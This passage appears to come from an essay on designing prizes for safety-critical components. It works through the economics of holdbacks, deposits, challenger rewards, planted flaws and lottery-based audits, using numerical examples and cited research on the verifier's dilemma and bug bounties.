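A sponsor could announce in advance that the judges have limited discretion to refuse an entry that passes the acceptance test. To refuse one, they would have to publish a concrete case in which the component fails its stated purpose, and pay the contributor $2,000 for revealing the gap in the test. This would protect honest contributors from arbitrary refusal, and even someone who submits a stationary cart would help to test the rules.

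Some contests combine the two approaches by adding up scores. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a competition in which entrants use language models to solve security puzzles. In 2024 its organisers began giving 50% of the marks for puzzles solved, 30% for creativity and 20% for presentation. An entrant who solved 90% of the puzzles and got 20 of the 50 judged marks would score 65 and lose to one who solved 60% and got 45 judged marks, for a score of 75.

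In a prize for safety components, good presentation shouldn't make up for a failed test, though it may in a teaching contest. It is safer to screen entries automatically and have people review only those that pass. The judges can then reject more entries but can't reinstate any that failed the screening.

### Trying out the rules first

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software. According to *SoK* (2026), an account of the contest, it wasn't realistic to perfect the design in advance, and the semifinal exposed two mistakes. First, teams got credit for repairing a flaw only if they had demonstrated it themselves, which disadvantaged systems that were good at repairs but poor at finding flaws. In the final, the organisers tested repairs against the flaws that any team had demonstrated. Second, the semifinal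 required too much engineering for each software project, so the final used the existing OSS-Fuzz tests.

The finalists then had three unscored rounds with separate tasks. *ATLANTIS* (2025), one finalist team's account, dates the first two to 1 April and 6 May 2025, which left five weeks in between to fix problems.

Those rounds let people practise under the rules. A sponsor could also pay people to find gaps in them. For example, it could publish a draft for a month and offer $2,000 for each of the first five gaps reported. This would cost up to $10,000, which is a lot for one $20,000 prize but reasonable if the same rules will cover fifty components.

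However, someone who finds a gap might save it for the main prize. If a convincing but flawed entry costs $2,000 to prepare, the finder would make $18,000 there. They would do better to wait unless the chance of someone else reporting the gap during the trial was at least 89%.

Sponsors will still find gaps in the rules after the prize opens, so they should number each version. If a contributor registers under version 3, the sponsor could judge the entry by version 3 for the next six months, so that a small repair to the rules doesn't invalidate months of honest work. But if a gap lets an unsafe component through, the sponsor should close it immediately for everyone and compensate registered contributors who can show that they have lost work.

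### Holding back part of the prize

A *holdback* is the part of a prize that the sponsor keeps until a period for challenges has passed. The sponsor can also ask for a deposit, which the contributor loses if someone exposes a flaw. Suppose:

- the prize R is $20,000
- honest work costs $12,000
- a flawed imitation that passes the acceptance test costs $2,000
- the sponsor holds back H and takes a deposit D
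- a challenger exposes the flaw with probability q.

Honest work makes $8,000. The imitation makes $18,000 minus an average loss of q(H + D). Honesty therefore pays at least as well if

q(H + D) ≥ 10,000

The right-hand side is the money a cheat saves on the work. The less likely challengers are to find the flaw, the more the contributor must have at stake:

| Chance of exposure | Total needed at stake | Holdback | Deposit |
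|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $11,111 | $11,111 | $0 |
| 50% | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| 25% | $40,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |

The prize size, R, doesn't appear in the condition because an honest contributor and a cheat gain equally from an increase in it. A larger prize helps only by giving the sponsor more to hold back.

A holdback also makes the trial period work better. With $20,000 at stake and a 50% chance of exposure, submitting the flawed entry earns $8,000 on average instead of $18,000. Someone who finds a gap during the trial should then report it if there is at least a 75% chance that someone else will.

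Challengers need a reward, which creates an opening for the engineer who plants a flaw and tells a friend where to look. If the friend collects B, the pair make 18,000 − (H + D) + B. Honest work pays at least as well if

H + D ≥ B + 10,000

With $20,000 at stake, the sponsor can pay a challenger up to $10,000 and must keep at least $10,000 of what the contributor forfeits. TrueBit similarly pays successful challengers at most half the deposit of the person they expose.

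The model assumes that the contributor could have done the work honestly. Somebody who lacks the skill would otherwise earn nothing, so deterring them requires q(H + D) to be at least $18,000. If the chance of exposure is 50%, they must have $36,000 at stake, including a $16,000 deposit.

The model also leaves out honest mistakes. If careful contributors still leave a flaw in 10% of their entries and the chance of exposure is 50%, the stake has to rise from $20,000 to $22,222. Each honest contributor then loses $1,111 on average, which would lead some to do other work instead.

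Delayed payment also costs money. Someone who borrows at 10% a year and waits six months for $20,000 pays $1,000 in interest. A longer challenge period probably raises q but also raises this cost.

Some good contributors don't have $20,000 for a deposit. A university or an insurer could guarantee it, but the guarantor would want to know whom it was backing. The prize would then lose some of its openness to strangers, which was one of its main attractions.

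### Why challengers stop looking

So far q has been fixed, but it depends on whether challengers look for cheating. If the holdback deters all cheating, challengers find nothing and stop looking, which makes cheating profitable again. Blockchain researchers call this the *verifier's dilemma*.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves that if checkers report only "success" or "fail", no system of payments can produce a stable outcome in which contributors always work honestly and checkers always check. *opML* (2024) analyses a simple game between contributors and checkers and finds that they settle into occasional cheating and occasional checks.

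The speed limiter is an example of such a mixture. Suppose one challenger can find any flaw in an entry by spending $1,000. The contributor has $30,000 at stake, and the reward for exposing a flaw is $15,000. The contributor is indifferent between honesty and cheating when the challenger checks a third of entries, and the challenger breaks even when one entry in fifteen is flawed. At those rates, about 6.7% of entries are flawed, and about 4.4% of all entries have flaws that go unnoticed because the challenger doesn't check them.

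| At stake | Challenger's reward | Flawed entries | Entries checked | Flaws that go unnoticed, as a share of all entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $15,000 | 6.7% | 33% | 4.4% |
| $60,000 | $15,000 | 6.7% | 17% | 5.6% |
| $60,000 | $50,000 | 2% | 17% | 1.7% |

Doubling the stake without raising the reward makes things slightly worse, because the challenger can then check half as often without making cheating attractive. A larger stake is useful mainly because it lets the sponsor raise the reward without making planted flaws profitable. In the last row, the reward is the highest the accomplice condition allows.

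A sponsor could instead invite more challengers. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models a sponsor who invites a crowd to look for something and gives one prize to a randomly chosen finder. Each person knows their own cost of searching but not other people's, and searches fully or not at all. A person searches if their cost is below a threshold, which falls as the crowd grows because each searcher is less likely to win.

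In one example, scaled to a $10,000 prize, people's costs of searching are spread evenly between $2,500 and $12,500, and each searcher has a 50% chance of finding the flaw. If 10 people are invited, the chance that somebody finds it is 48%. With 100 it is 74%, and with 1,000 it is 79%. The chance levels off at about 80% however many people are invited, because on average only slightly more than three of them think the search worthwhile. If some people would search for almost no money, for instance because they enjoy it, a large enough crowd is practically certain to find the flaw.

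A larger crowd can do worse. In another example, most people's costs are close to the value of the prize and only a few people have much lower costs. Going from two people to four reduces the chance of success from 31.1% to 29.2%. The effect is small, and Gersbach and colleagues show that it disappears when the flaw is hard enough to find.

The formula for a very large crowd also gives the best prize. If finding the flaw is worth $50,000 to the sponsor and the other figures stay the same, the sponsor should offer about $12,800 and accept a 10% chance that nobody finds it. A larger prize would improve the odds of finding the flaw, but the improvement would be worth less to the sponsor than the extra prize money.

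These examples assume that the verified component has a flaw, which searchers can't know in advance. With a $10,000 prize, a lone searcher who has a 50% chance of finding a flaw expects $5,000 if there is one. If the cheapest search costs $2,500, nobody will look unless they believe there is at least a 50% chance that the component is flawed. If they put that chance at 10%, the prize must exceed $50,000 before anyone looks. The accomplice condition then requires each contributor to have more than $60,000 at stake.

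A sponsor can also pay a few experts to search regardless of what they expect to find. *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes*, a summary of an earlier version of the crowdsearch research, reports that paid experts can make a bounty more efficient even though they drive away some of the crowd.

### Paying people who find nothing

A sponsor that pays people whether or not they find a flaw needs a way to make sure they look properly. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this problem in a proposed "regulatory market", where governments set safety targets and AI companies must hire private regulators to show that they meet the targets. Regulators can be thorough or lax, and companies can be safe always, never, or only when their regulator is thorough.

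The paper compares two ways for a government to pay regulators. Under *bounty incentives*, the government pays a regulator only for catching unsafe companies. Under *vigilant incentives*, it pays every regulator but takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour.

In the paper's main example, being thorough costs a regulator 1 unit, the government pays 1.2 units, and a thorough regulator catches 60% of unsafe companies. A lax one catches none. The regulator's average profit is then:

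| Companies are | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only when the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most. Under bounty incentives, a thorough regulator makes companies behave safely and then has nobody to catch, so raising a bounty it never collects doesn't help. Under vigilant incentives, a regulator gains from being thorough as long as the payment exceeds the cost of doing so. If lax regulators caught some unsafe companies too, the payment would have to be higher.

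This result depends on companies seeing how thorough their regulator is before they decide how to behave. Contributors to a prize may not know how hard challengers will look, so some will misjudge it and get caught. A bounty might therefore work better for prizes than in the model. But contributors can look up how often challengers have succeeded, and will adjust if nobody has claimed a reward for a year.

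Vigilant incentives only partly solve the problem. In the top row, where companies are safe regardless, a lax regulator makes 1.2 and a thorough one only 0.2. In the paper's simulations, some regulators become complacent and unsafe behaviour returns.

The sponsor must also have some other way of discovering what reviewers missed, which is difficult to arrange for a prize. Suppose a careful review of a speed limiter costs $1,000 more than a quick glance, and the reviewer must repay the fee if a missed flaw comes to light. If 10% of entries are flawed and half of those flaws eventually come to light, a careless reviewer loses the fee only 5% of the time, so the fee would have to be $20,000 to make the careful review worthwhile. If the sponsor secretly put a flaw into one in five of the entries under review, a fee of $5,000 would be enough.

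### Planting a flaw to keep people looking

Certora's contests use injected bugs to measure how good a specification is. A sponsor can also plant a flaw to give challengers a reason to look. Simulations in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) support this idea. They suggest that miners have more incentive to skip verification as invalid transactions become rarer, and that designers might do well to ensure that some are invalid.

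Teutsch and Reitwießner argue that paying people to check doesn't ensure that they check properly, and that paying them for the bugs they find works only if they expect to find some. TrueBit therefore forces a wrong answer about once in every thousand tasks and pays a jackpot to whoever spots it. The person doing the work commits to a right answer and a wrong one before random numbers determine which to submit, and challengers can't tell which one was submitted without checking it.

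The rarer the forced errors, the larger the jackpot must be. If a careful check costs $500 and one task in a thousand has a forced error, the jackpot must be at least $500,000. If one task in twenty has a forced error, $10,000 is enough. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of these jackpots the system's "Achilles' heel", because people will look for ways to win them without checking anything.

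*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) raises two practical objections to planting deliberate mistakes. If only entries from the sponsor's own staff contain them, challengers may check those entries and ignore the rest. Somebody also has to cover the deposits that those entries forfeit. The paper suggests hiding "Easter eggs" instead, rewards that challengers can find only by searching properly and could collect even when the work is sound.

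In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024) add planted bugs to the crowdsearch model and allow for there being no real bug. They find that one planted bug is enough, because its only purpose is to attract searchers, and a single bug that is easy to find does this at least as well as several harder ones.

One of their examples has two possible searchers, whose search costs are spread evenly between zero and an upper limit. Suppose that limit is $10,000, a real bug is worth $20,000 to the sponsor and has a 50% chance of existing, and each searcher who looks for it has a 50% chance of finding it if it exists. With a $5,000 budget and no planted bug, the chance that a real bug is found if it exists is 12%. Using part of that budget to reward finding a planted bug raises the chance to 21%, and the sponsor's average gain after paying rewards rises from about $880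 to $1,110. Planting a bug would not help if the budget were above about $9,400, because the sponsor could then attract enough searchers without one.

The model also gives the cost of restoring effort when real flaws are rare. In the earlier example of a large crowd whose cheapest search costs $2,500, a $10,000 prize for a real flaw attracts nobody if the chance that one exists is 10%. If the sponsor adds a planted flaw that every searcher will find, also worth $10,000, about 4.3 people search on average, and they have an 88% chance of finding a real flaw if there is one. But the sponsor pays out about $10,750 each time and finds a real flaw only 8.8% of the time, so each real flaw costs about $122,000. That price could be reasonable if the component keeps carts from hitting people but far too high if it sorts parcels.

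These figures are based on the assumption that anyone who starts searching looks for every flaw, which may often be wrong. A real challenger might find the easy planted flaw, collect $10,000 and stop searching. The sponsor can make the planted flaw about as hard to find as a real one, but then needs a larger reward to attract the same number of people.

For a verified component, the sponsor would have to plant the flaw where a proof checker can't detect it. The sponsor could circulate a version of the cart's description that assumes the speed sensor is perfectly accurate, along with a valid proof based on that assumption. It must also make sure nobody installs that version.

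Challengers need to know that the sponsor really planted a flaw. The sponsor can prove this afterwards with a hash, as a contest organiser can for hidden bugs. Gersbach and colleagues also suggest a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that could show a flaw exists without revealing where it is. Unlike a hash, it would convince challengers before they start searching, but it is much harder to build.

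A planted flaw also helps judges who have too many reports to read. Gersbach and colleagues cite 2017 research in which fewer than 25% of reports on major bug bounty platforms were valid. Judges could start with reports from people who also found the planted flaw, since those people have presumably examined the component.

### Choosing entries by lottery

A lottery is a more direct way to keep q from falling when flaws are rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that independent teams verify a fixed share of important safety claims, chosen by lottery so that neither the researchers nor the journal can steer the auditors towards the strongest work. Navaie also proposes random checks of the code and data behind published papers.

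The proposal is untested, but it addresses a lack of outside checking. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but the result fits the earlier finding that checking brings few rewards.

Suppose auditors find 90% of flaws in speed limiters and charge $3,000 per entry. If audits are the only way that flaws come to light, the holdback condition gives:

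| Share of entries audited | Chance of exposing a flaw | Needed at stake | Average audit cost per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | $11,111 | $3,000 |
| 50% | 45% | $22,222 | $1,500 |
| 25% | 22.5% | $44,444 | $750 |
| 10% | 9% | $111,111 | $300 |

Auditing half the entries looks like a sensible compromise, since a $20,000 holdback and a $2,222 deposit would cover the stake. Auditing one in ten saves another $1,200 per entry but requires a deposit of more than $91,000, which would exclude almost everyone.

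The sponsor should draw the lottery after contributors have submitted their work, using a random number that nobody controls. TrueBit gets part of its randomness from a blockchain record that doesn't exist until after the work is submitted. Its designers also recommend that challengers choose what to check at random, so that a cheat can't predict which tasks they will ignore. If tasks get an average of five challengers each, the chance that a particular task gets none is below 1%.

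Auditors can be tempted to be lazy, just as regulators and challengers can. The sponsor can plant a flaw in some of the entries it sends them and take back the fee if they miss it. Navaie acknowledges that a well-funded contributor might still produce work that looks thorough enough to satisfy an auditor. In that case, auditing more entries won't help much unless the auditors also get more time with each one.

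The share of entries chosen by lottery for audit should depend on what happens if a component fails. Navaie suggests stricter checks for claims that people will use to justify deployment than for claims in early research. A sponsor might audit every speed limiter for carts that work among people, and one in four of those for carts that run behind a fence.
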